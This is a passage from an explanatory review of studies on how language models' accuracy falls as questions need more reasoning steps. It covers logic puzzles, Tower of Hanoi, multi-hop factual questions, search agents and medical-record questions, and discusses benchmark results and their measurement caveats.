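| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.5% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 66.0% | 76.5% |
| o3-mini (trained reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
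| QwQ-32B (trained reasoning) | 95.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% | not tested | 89.5% |

GPT-4o did worse on two-step questions than on ten-step ones. The standard prompt asked for only "True" or "False", and on two-step questions the model mostly answered that way. For one operator, TARN, its two-step responses averaged five tokens and 36% were right. At three steps it wrote about 320 tokens despite the instruction and got 98% right. When Rao and colleagues told it to show its work on two-step TARN questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 100%. The dip therefore occurred because the model didn't write out its steps, and a curve of accuracy against depth can be misleading if the model changes methods partway along it.

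Llama's decline has a similar cause. On QUEX, the operator where it did worst, its accuracy fell to 40% at nine steps, and its wrong responses averaged two tokens, compared with 340 for its correct ones. On familiar operators it still scored 94% at ten steps. QwQ-32B declined on familiar operators too, from 100% at five steps to 88.5% at ten, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that its accuracy will hold steady as steps are added. The team didn't record QwQ's response lengths, so it's unclear whether the model ran out of tokens.

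Many of these ten-step questions can also be answered in fewer steps. If the last value in a chain of ANDs is false, the whole chain is false, whatever came before. Six of the nine operators have a shortcut like this, and because the values are random, the last value alone determines the answer to about half of their questions. XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, has no such shortcut, although a model could count the true values instead of following the chain. GPT-4o scored 100% on a renamed XOR at ten steps.

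Claude Sonnet 4 made a stranger kind of error on seven-step questions. In all 31 of its wrong answers, it worked through the seven steps correctly, arrived at "True" and then answered "False". When shown the same reasoning in a new conversation, it read off the right value all 31 times. These are reasoning errors in the sense used here, but they occur after the reasoning, so checking the steps alone would miss them. Accuracy recovered at eight steps, and Rao and colleagues have only a conjecture about why. With a structured prompt that made the model look up each row of the truth table, errors on a new set of 300 seven-step questions fell from 34 to none.

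### Where accuracy collapses

Accuracy declines more steeply on harder problems, even in models trained to reason. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at graded levels of complexity, and gave DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini 100 problems at each level. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the lowest levels and fell towards zero as complexity rose. Complexity is defined differently for different types of problem, for example as the number of operations, the size of a matrix or the number of corners of a polygon, so problems at a higher level can have harder steps as well as more of them.

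The team examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for the causes of its errors. In about 38% of its wrong responses at the lowest level, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. On problems about the rank of a matrix, calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at the first level to less than 40% at the seventh, and guesses about the answer replaced much of it. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those at the easier levels. The model increasingly skipped calculations, so accumulated arithmetic mistakes don't fully explain its errors. A guessed answer is also closer to confabulation than to omission. Another language model, o4-mini, sorted the reasoning into calculation and guesswork, so these proportions may include classification errors.

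On one family of counting problems, Sun and colleagues allowed up to 32 tries and counted a success if any try was right. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at the lower levels but stayed at zero at the sixth, although a program could solve their sixth-level example by tracking just 36 states.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found the same pattern with four puzzles, and their results set off a public dispute. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without trained reasoning. They ran 25 attempts at each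 size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the versions without trained reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did clearly better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the models could not reliably carry out the procedure even when it was given to them.

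Part of the collapse comes from plotting accuracy against the number of disks. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move would produce a steep drop. But a constant error rate can't explain all of it. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve the eight-disk puzzle 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but with eight, almost none of the solutions it tried in its reasoning were right.

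### The replies to *The Illusion of Thinking*

One of the two main objections Lawsen (2025) raised in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* was that the models hit output limits or stopped early to save space. He cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop listing moves "to avoid making this too long". He estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a model with 64,000 tokens could write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but he concedes that most of the models failed before nine. An eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. The output limit therefore can't explain the collapse, although a habit of stopping early might explain some of it.

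In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. This counts against early stopping as the main cause, since a model that only abbreviated its list would make valid moves until it stopped. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and its accuracy still collapsed.

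The other objection, that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing on puzzles with no solution, was plainly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same point and repeats the experiment on solvable sizes only. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible sizes, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

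Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Lawsen observes that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles offer many possible moves at every turn. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer in training data. If either explanation is right, the number of steps predicts accuracy poorly unless the steps are similarly difficult.

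Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and writing a program is a different task from making 32,767 moves in order. Together with the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help, the test suggests that the models knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes while carrying it out.

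### Thousands of simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task to test execution alone. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and then named words whose values it had to add to a running total. Each step required only a look-up and an addition, so the model needed no outside knowledge or plan.

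In one experiment, models received one word per turn and had to answer immediately with an updated running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, kept its total free of mistakes in fewer than half of the runs. The success rate of individual steps fell as the conversation went on, so the constant rate assumed in p^k did not hold.

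To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. More errors in the history led to more errors at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, but they too got worse when it contained some. Qwen3 models with trained reasoning did not get worse, possibly because their reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the history helped the other models in a similar way. These findings are about mistakes in earlier turns and may not hold for mistakes within one long chain of reasoning.

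A second experiment put all the words into one turn and measured how many a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all failed beyond six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed even at four, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 100. Among leading models trained to reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

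These figures help explain how models can fail on long chains even though their accuracy stays level over short ones. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean one error in about 9,750 steps. Over seven steps, that error rate would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no benchmark of ordinary size could detect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives one error in about 540 steps, which would lower accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over seven steps.

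These 2025 models could do only up to six steps in a single pass, without writing them out, though Sinha and colleagues note that further training on the task might change the result. Larger models also seem to do better. In Kurtulush's experiment, accuracy on GSM8K when answering directly rose from 23.1% for the 7B Qwen model to 39.9% for the 32B model.

Models also fail more often on longer practical tasks, but the length they can handle has grown quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on software and similar work, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Task length is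 not the same as reasoning depth, because an afternoon's work may consist of many short, independent jobs, and a ten-minute problem may be one long chain of dependent steps.

### Prompting models that already reason

An instruction to "think step by step" may add little if a model has already been trained to reason in steps. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested this on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with that instruction and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly.

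Among models without trained reasoning, step-by-step prompting raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 4.4% rise for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant. Answers often became less consistent, however. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%, which means the prompt sometimes caused errors on questions the model otherwise got right every time. Many of these models also wrote out some reasoning when given no instruction either way, so everyday users may already get part of the benefit without the prompt.

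For models with trained reasoning, the effect was small. The instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made responses take 20% to 80% longer. Meincke and colleagues didn't sort the questions by depth, so their results show only overall accuracy, not how accuracy changes with depth. These models also still use their built-in reasoning when told to answer directly, so the comparison can't measure what that reasoning contributes.

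More reasoning can also hurt when the task is to discover a rule. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short records of games with hidden rules and asked them to work out the rules. On one unusual chess rule, models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while models trained to reason were right less than 25% of the time. The pairs were not well matched, since DeepSeek-V3 is about twenty times as large as the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that the team used. The researchers attribute the failures to splitting the task up badly, solving a part wrongly or stopping at the wrong point. Prompts that guided the models through each of these stages improved accuracy without retraining, so the way the steps are structured can matter even where a general request to reason adds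 almost nothing.

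## Question answering over several facts

In most of the arithmetic and logic tasks, the question contained all the information needed, and each step applied a rule the model had already learned. In factual questions, each step needs a fact that the model must recall from training or find in a document, so a chain can fail because a fact is missing as well as because the reasoning is wrong. If the note about order 52 left out which plant makes pumps, written reasoning could not supply the name. Even a model that has learned every fact must still retrieve the right one at each step.

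Multi-hop questions require a model to combine several facts. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues took questions whose parts a model could answer separately and measured the share it still got wrong as a whole, which they called the compositionality gap. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but the gap did not shrink. Chain-of-thought prompting did narrow it. Trivedi and colleagues (2022) built MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, by joining single questions so that each later one depended on an earlier answer. This makes it harder to guess the final answer from the last clause alone. Later studies have used MuSiQue's questions heavily.

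### Omanic's four-step questions

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends MuSiQue questions to four hops and records the right answer to every step, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. Ten students checked and corrected its test set of 967 questions, each with four answer options.

One question asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* began a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates. The answers to the steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. The question has four hops by Gu and colleagues' count, but its reasoning depth is three because the committee calculation doesn't depend on Shaw or Ireland.

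The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models. For the single steps, the models received the correct answers to earlier steps.

| Model and prompt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
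| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 72.6 |

When models could answer all four steps of a question separately, they still got only about 60% of the whole questions right under direct answering, averaged across the models. This overstates how often they worked out the answer, because a random pick is right a quarter of the time. If the models guessed whenever they were stuck, they worked out only about 47% of the answers.

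Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, which cut the compositionality gap from about 40% to 18%. The gain shrank as models missed more of the single steps, and it disappeared when they missed three. Writing out the steps helps a model combine facts but can't supply the ones it lacks, a limit Gu and colleagues call a knowledge floor.

The small model Qwen3-8B scored 25.7% when answering directly, about what guessing would give, and 56.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt added no facts, so the model must already have known many of the facts it needed but been unable to combine them without writing out the steps. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar questions raised its direct score to 53.6%, slightly below its score with the prompt.

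### A higher level with the decline still there

Gu and colleagues also let models carry their own answers from step to step, including any mistakes. When models answered directly, the average error rate on step 4 reached 33.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average error rate at every step, but errors still became more common towards the end of the chain.

The prompt therefore raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined from step to step. Even with correct earlier answers, GPT-5.4 made 3.3 times as many errors on step 4 as on step 1 with the prompt, compared with 2.4 times without it. The decline was somewhat flatter in percentage points, at 14 with the prompt and 20 without. It was slightly steeper in odds, with the odds of a correct answer falling to 0.26 of their starting value with the prompt and 0.33 without. The other two models in the table also lost fewer percentage points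 with the prompt, while the fall in their odds hardly changed. With the prompt, all three models still got about one in five last steps wrong.

Those errors add up over a whole question. Multiplying GPT-5.4's accuracies on the four steps with the prompt gives 66%, the expected accuracy on whole questions if errors are independent. The model answered 71% of whole questions correctly, and lucky guesses among the four answer options could explain the difference.

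Inherited mistakes, however, explain few of the errors at step 4. Models averaged a 28.3% error rate there even when given the correct earlier answers, and relying on their own answers added only 4.7 points. The last step is itself harder. In the *Candida* question, it requires subtracting 35 from 1968 and then recalling which Irish party dates from 1933, whereas the first step requires only knowing who wrote a well-known play. Every question in Omanic has four hops, so the results show where in a chain models fail but not how accuracy changes with the number of hops.

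Some individual results also differ from the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, and its accuracy on step 4 fell from 45.5% to 26.8%. Its responses averaged 6,453 tokens, so the scoring program may have missed some answers or the model may have reached its output limit. Gu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score when it had to write an answer instead of choosing one, because the scoring program often missed answers inside long explanations. The same model averaged 611 tokens when told to answer directly, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4, so its "direct" score probably includes some written reasoning.

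The prompt did not help two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One fell from 75.9% to 72.7% and the other from 69.5% to 69.3%, consistent with what Meincke and colleagues found for models trained to reason.

A multiple-choice test also hides which kind of error a model makes. A model that can't work out the party must still choose one, so where it would have said "I cannot tell", it makes a guess that may be right or wrong.

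### Facts that fail to come up

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small models to find out why a model might miss a question when it knows every fact in it. They had the models answer questions of two to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark without writing steps, and also tested them on each single fact. Their counts give the compositionality gap at each depth.

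| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

These figures cover only questions whose individual facts the model knew, so missing facts can't explain this rise. Both models had more trouble combining three facts than two, and GPT-J had even more trouble with four.

To see what the models were computing, Liu and colleagues copied a model's internal numbers for one token at one layer into a separate prompt. The text the model then wrote could reveal which person or place those numbers represented. If models resolved one hop at a time, as in the account of order 52, each intermediate answer would appear in an earlier layer than the next.

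With longer questions, the intermediate answers often did not appear before the final one. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 got right, the team could read the final answer from the last token of the question at about layer 4, on average, but could not read the first intermediate answer from the subject's name until about layer 6. They suggest that the wording of the question can produce a likely answer before the model has worked through the intermediate steps. When they disrupted the early layers at the end of the question, GPT-J became much less likely to give the right answer, while Llama 3 depended more on the subject's name. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to have relied more on these early answers based on wording.

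On questions that the models got wrong despite having learned every fact, the early layers represented the facts for later hops only weakly. The later layers often failed to distinguish the right answer from the alternatives. A model may retrieve a fact when asked for it directly but not when the fact is part of a longer question. Written steps could help by turning the last hop into something close to a direct question, such as which Irish party dates from 1933.

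Failed recall is only one possible explanation. A model that is about to give a wrong answer will probably represent the right answer weakly whatever the cause, so the weak representation could be a symptom of the failure. Both models are very small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the findings hold for larger ones.

### When the documents are in the prompt

A model may not use the facts it is given. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, built 3,100 multi-hop questions around facts that contradict a model's training or are new to it, such as the capital of an invented country called Fyldros. They report that models tended to rely on outdated memories when these conflicted with the supplied facts, and to make up an answer when they had no relevant memory. Their method checks the answer to each step and, if it looks unreliable, uses the model's confidence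 to choose between memory and documents. In one test with GPT-4o, it reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for an earlier method. Some multi-step answers therefore fail because the model uses the wrong source at one step, which can happen at any depth.

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, studied how chains go wrong when the prompt mixes the right documents with irrelevant ones. They gave six models questions from three benchmarks, including MuSiQue, and labelled 1,080 responses by hand. They counted a hop each time the reasoning moved to a new document and compared the total with the number of hops required. If every fact about order 52 came from a separate document, their seven categories would look like this.

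| What the model writes | Category |
|---|---|
| Order 52 is for a pump, Gdansk makes pumps, Gdansk shuts on 3 and 4 July | Right number of steps, all correct |
| Order 52 is for a pump, Turin makes pumps, Turin shuts on 10 August | Right number of steps, some wrong |
| Order 52 is for a pump, Gdansk makes pumps | Too few steps, all correct |
| Order 52 is for a valve, Turin makes valves | Too few steps, some wrong |
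| The full correct chain, then the dates for Turin | Surplus steps at the end |
| The dates for Turin first, then some or all of the chain | Surplus steps early on or in between |
| An account of who placed order 52 | Misread question |

Two further labels recorded whether the model had used all the necessary documents and whether it had repeated itself or dwelt on irrelevant detail.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, did much worse on questions that needed more hops, scoring 53% at two hops, 16% at three and 9% at four. Yadav and colleagues call these scores accuracy, but the figures come from a chart of response categories and appear to be the share of responses with the right number of steps and no mistakes. A response that checked one unnecessary document would lower the score even if its answer was right. On MuSiQue, for example, DeepSeek-R1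 answered most questions correctly, but a much lower share of its responses had flawless reasoning chains.

The samples were also small. The published percentages for four-hop questions include 9%, 45% and 73%, which match 1/11, 5/11 and 8/11 after rounding. If there were only eleven such questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% runs from about 2% to 38%. The drop from two hops to three is much better supported than the drop from three to four.

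The 70-billion-parameter version of the same model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much steadier as the number of hops increased. Claude still added irrelevant steps early or midway through the chain on 45% of four-hop questions, so at most 55% of its chains on those questions were flawless.

Across the benchmarks, extra steps were more common than missing ones. Extra steps early in a chain did more harm than those at the end, presumably because a model that continues after finding the answer can still report it. Chains that left out a needed step rarely led to a correct answer. These are omissions in Park and colleagues' sense of a skipped step. A chain with such an omission may end in an invented answer, a refusal or a wrong conclusion, but the study does not separate these outcomes. It also has no direct-answering condition, so it can't show whether written reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy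 on questions that need more steps.

The team then had another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, assign the categories. On the easiest benchmark, its labels matched the human labels for 74% to 93% of responses, depending on which model had written them. On MuSiQue, the range was 47% to 78%. Studies that use a model to sort errors may therefore be least reliable on the hardest questions.

### Agents that search for the evidence

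In practical work, the model has to find the right documents itself. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model from each of six companies as an agent that could search and read files. The September 2026 audit used 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Sánchez gives the example of an analyst deciding whether a fund may buy more of a holding. The analyst has to find the fund rules in force on a given date, the clause that limits large holdings and the fund's current value, which are in three documents that don't mention one another.

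Each agent tried every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with those files mixed in with others. The table pools the six models' results.

| Declared hops | Questions | Relevant files only | Buried files | Range across models, buried files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 97% | 92–100% |
| 3 | 9 | 93% | 80% | 70–89% |
| 4 | 17 | 84% | 70% | 67–75% |
| 5 | 7 | 66% | 57% | 38–71% |

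Strong agents that could take many turns and run their own searches still did much worse on the longer questions. Adding extra files made them search more and lowered their accuracy by 13 or 14 points at three and four hops and by 9 at five. Beyond two hops, the extra files did not make accuracy fall any faster as the number of hops grew.

The number of hops is how many look-ups a question was designed to require. Sánchez confirmed that none of the questions spelled out its own steps, but did not show that a five-hop question needs all five look-ups. Questions with more hops may also be harder in other ways. Only seven questions have five hops, so one unusually hard question could lower the five-hop score by 14 points.

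The scoring adds further uncertainty. The program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed more forms, 46 of the 282 answers marked wrong were marked right, and all 46 came from ten questions. If most of those ten are long questions, part of the decline in the table comes from the scoring. Sánchez also found two questions that conflicted with their source documents, and the figures by hop still include them.

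The agents were often sure of their wrong answers. They had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and with buried files, 72% of the wrong answers that included a rating were rated at least 80. Under a provisional rescoring, that share fell to about 50%. No agent declined to answer, but the format required an answer and abstaining earned no credit. The audit therefore doesn't show whether agents would start abstaining on deeper questions if they had the choice.

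### Confidence with part of the evidence

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, argues that confident invention peaks on three-hop questions, particularly when the model has one of the facts it needs. For instance, learning that Gdansk makes the pump in order 52 might lead a model to confidently invent a shutdown date.

This claim rests on a measure of how misleading the model's confidence was, not how often it invented answers. Lathkar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer questions using passages from an ordinary search system, then compared its answers with those from a second system that searched a network of linked facts. A question counted as needing help if the second system's answer scored higher. Lathkar's score is the probability that a randomly chosen question needing help received a more confident answer than a randomly chosen one that did not need help. A score of 0.5 means confidence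 carries no information, and anything higher means it misleads. A program estimated confidence from the wording, mainly how often the model hedged and how many names it used.

In a comparison across several benchmarks, the score was 0.42 for one-hop questions, 0.45 and 0.50 for two sets of two-hop questions, and 0.70 for three-hop questions from MuSiQue. But a third set of two-hop questions, which asked the model to compare two things, scored 0.69. The benchmarks also differ in ways other than depth. In a comparison limited to MuSiQue and using a simpler measure of confidence, the peak at three hops disappears.

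| MuSiQue questions | No fact supplied | One correct fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| 3 hops | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| 4 hops | 0.672 | 0.649 |

Three-hop questions had the lowest score before the model received any facts, and two-hop questions still had the highest score afterwards. Only the three-hop score rose when Lathkar supplied one fact and then fell with more, to 0.595 with two facts and 0.536 with all three.

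Even this rise is uncertain. With 160 three-hop questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly the size of the rise, and the published significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the other scores. Lathkar also kept the original labels after adding facts. If an extra fact helped the model answer a question correctly and more confidently, the question was still labeled as needing help, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more confident errors.

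The effect also varies by model. Claude Haiku's score peaked with two facts, while Llama 3.1 8B's score did not rise with one fact. Lathkar proposes, as a rule, that the score starts to rise once the model has about a third of the facts. Lathkar also expects a weaker rise on four-hop questions, but the score on those fell.

These results don't show how the rate of confabulation changes with depth. But they give some reason to distrust confident wording on multi-step questions, which is consistent with the high ratings Sánchez's agents gave to wrong answers.

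Lathkar also tried a prompt that told the model how many of the facts it had and asked it to express uncertainty about the rest. The reported improvement, from 0.656 to 0.538, is between Claude Sonnet without this instruction and GPT-4o with it. GPT-4o appears to have scored 0.564 without the instruction, so the instruction may have made very little difference within a single model.

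## Questions about medical records

Unlike Sánchez's agents, the models in Basu's study could decline to answer. The study found a depth penalty that written reasoning did not reduce and a shift from invented facts to missing answers. Both of these main results depend on how much of each record the models saw and on how a second model marked their answers.

### Clinicians' questions and shortened records

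The questions come from *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from patients' records at Stanford. Fifteen clinicians, with no particular patient in mind, wrote 983 instructions for an imagined assistant, for example to say whether a patient had ever taken a statin. A search program then proposed matching records, and the team kept the pairs that made sense. For 303 instructions, a different clinician read the full record and wrote a reference answer, as if answering on the date of the last entry.

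Basu found 313 usable questions in the released data and collected complete responses to 301. Before any testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the study, sorted the questions into four levels of depth.

| Level | What the question needs | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fact from the record | The patient's current allergies | 111 |
| 2 | Two facts, or one fact and a threshold | Whether the white-cell count was high on admission | 46 |
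| 3 | Three steps, often with medical knowledge from outside the record | Whether current guidelines make the patient eligible for extra breast-cancer screening | 42 |
| 4 | A synthesis of four or more entries | A summary of all specialist consultations that flags unresolved recommendations | 102 |

These labels are less certain than they look in the table. When GPT-4o applied the same rules to a sample of 50 questions, it chose the same level as Claude for 60% of them. Three physicians who labelled the sample agreed with one another only moderately, and disagreed mostly about the line between levels 2 and 3. Basu reports that the physicians' majority label matched Claude's on 47 of the 50 questions, but also that only 37 had an unambiguous majority, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

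Basu turned each record into plain chronological text and cut it to 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, which removed text from around 95% of the records. The median MedAlign record has 223,934 characters in its original format, which includes a lot of markup.

For direct answering, the model received the shortened record, the question and an instruction to answer concisely. The extended-thinking condition used the same prompt and allowed up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The structured prompt had the four steps described earlier, one of which told the model to quote the relevant entries. GPT-4o-mini then compared every response with the clinician's reference answer and classified it as correct, an omission, a hallucination (confabulation) or a reasoning error.

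### Accuracy at the four levels

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All questions | Points lost, level 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 24.6 | 13.0 |
| Extended thinking | 34.2 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Structured prompt | 28.8 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 15.1 |

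Accuracy fell with depth in every condition, and slightly more in the two with reasoning. Each additional level of depth multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 with direct answering and by 0.70 with extended thinking.

Basu's main test of flattening is the ratio between two such factors, known as the interaction. A ratio of 1 means reasoning leaves the slope unchanged, and a higher ratio means it flattens the decline. The ratio was 0.97 for extended thinking (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.13) and 0.90 for the structured prompt (0.71 to 1.15).

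Basu concedes that the test had little power at levels 2 and 3, which have only 46 and 42 questions, and could have missed a small flattening effect. It is much less likely to have missed a large one. Completely cancelling a factor of 0.72 would require a ratio of about 1.39, well above the top of both intervals. Kurtulush's results on competition mathematics give a ratio of about 1.4 per depth group. The two depth scales are not equivalent, but if written reasoning had flattened the decline on medical records as much as it did in mathematics, this test would probably have detected it.

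The structured prompt produced 16 fewer correct answers than direct answering. Levels 2 to 4 accounted for 14 of those losses, with correct answers falling from 40 to 26. One would expect a prompt that spells out the steps to help most on these questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 69% of level 1 questions, which need only a single fact. If each step had an independent 30.6% chance of being right, accuracy would fall to about 9% for two steps and below 1% for four, but it fell only to 17.6%. Most failures must therefore have a cause that affects questions at every level, such as missing evidence or strict marking, which step-by-step reasoning would not fix.

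### How much the model reasoned

Extended thinking may have made little difference because the model did little of it. Basu estimated that the model's reasoning averaged 70 tokens at level 1 and 136 at level 4, out of the 3,000 allowed. The increase with depth fits the theoretical expectation that deeper questions need more steps. At any given level, though, correct answers came with shorter reasoning than wrong ones, so the model seems to have reasoned longer on questions that were difficult for it, without reaching the right answer.

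These token counts are probably too low. Basu counted the words in the reasoning that the service returned and multiplied by 1.3. But according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Building with extended thinking*, the service by default returns a summary of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, written by another model. Anthropic's later documentation, *Thinking*, adds that no display setting returns the original text. Customers are billed for the full reasoning, so the billing figures would have given a better count. The model may have used far more than 136 tokens, and how close it came to its limit is unknown.

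Basu also raised the limit to 16,000 tokens. Only 179 of the 301 questions finished within 30 minutes, including just 17 of the 42 at level 3. A model that used all 16,000 tokens would exceed 30 minutes only if it wrote fewer than nine tokens a second, so trouble with the service is a more likely cause of the timeouts than long reasoning. On the questions that finished, direct answering was right 41 times and the larger allowance 46 times. The interaction ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. Because that interval includes a substantial flattening, this condition adds little to the other two.

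OpenAI's o4-mini, which Basu set to its highest reasoning effort, gives firmer evidence because the service reports how many tokens the model used. The model averaged 739 tokens at level 1 and 1,431 at level 4, but its accuracy still fell by 18 points between them. There is no way to tell whether reasoning made the decline less steep, because no version of o4-mini answers without reasoning.

### Other models and added text

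The same pattern appeared in every model Basu tried and with every change to the input. Each row gives the percentage of correct answers on the 301 questions.

| Model and input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
| o4-mini | 36.9 | 34.8 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-billion-parameter version | 28.8 | 34.8 | 21.4 | 11.8 |
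| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct, with keyword search | 29.7 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct, with search by meaning | 40.5 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct, 32,000 characters | 30.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 14.7 |

Each additional level multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58 for GPT-4o and by 0.80 for the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's advantage was almost entirely at levels 3 and 4. DeepSeek-R1 ran on a local machine with too little memory for the standard text, so it received only 4,000 characters of each record.

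In each of the two search conditions, a program picked the five 200-character passages that best matched the question and placed them before the shortened record. One program matched words and the other matched meanings. Neither made the decline significantly less steep. Basu takes this as a sign that the difficulty is in combining facts, not finding them.

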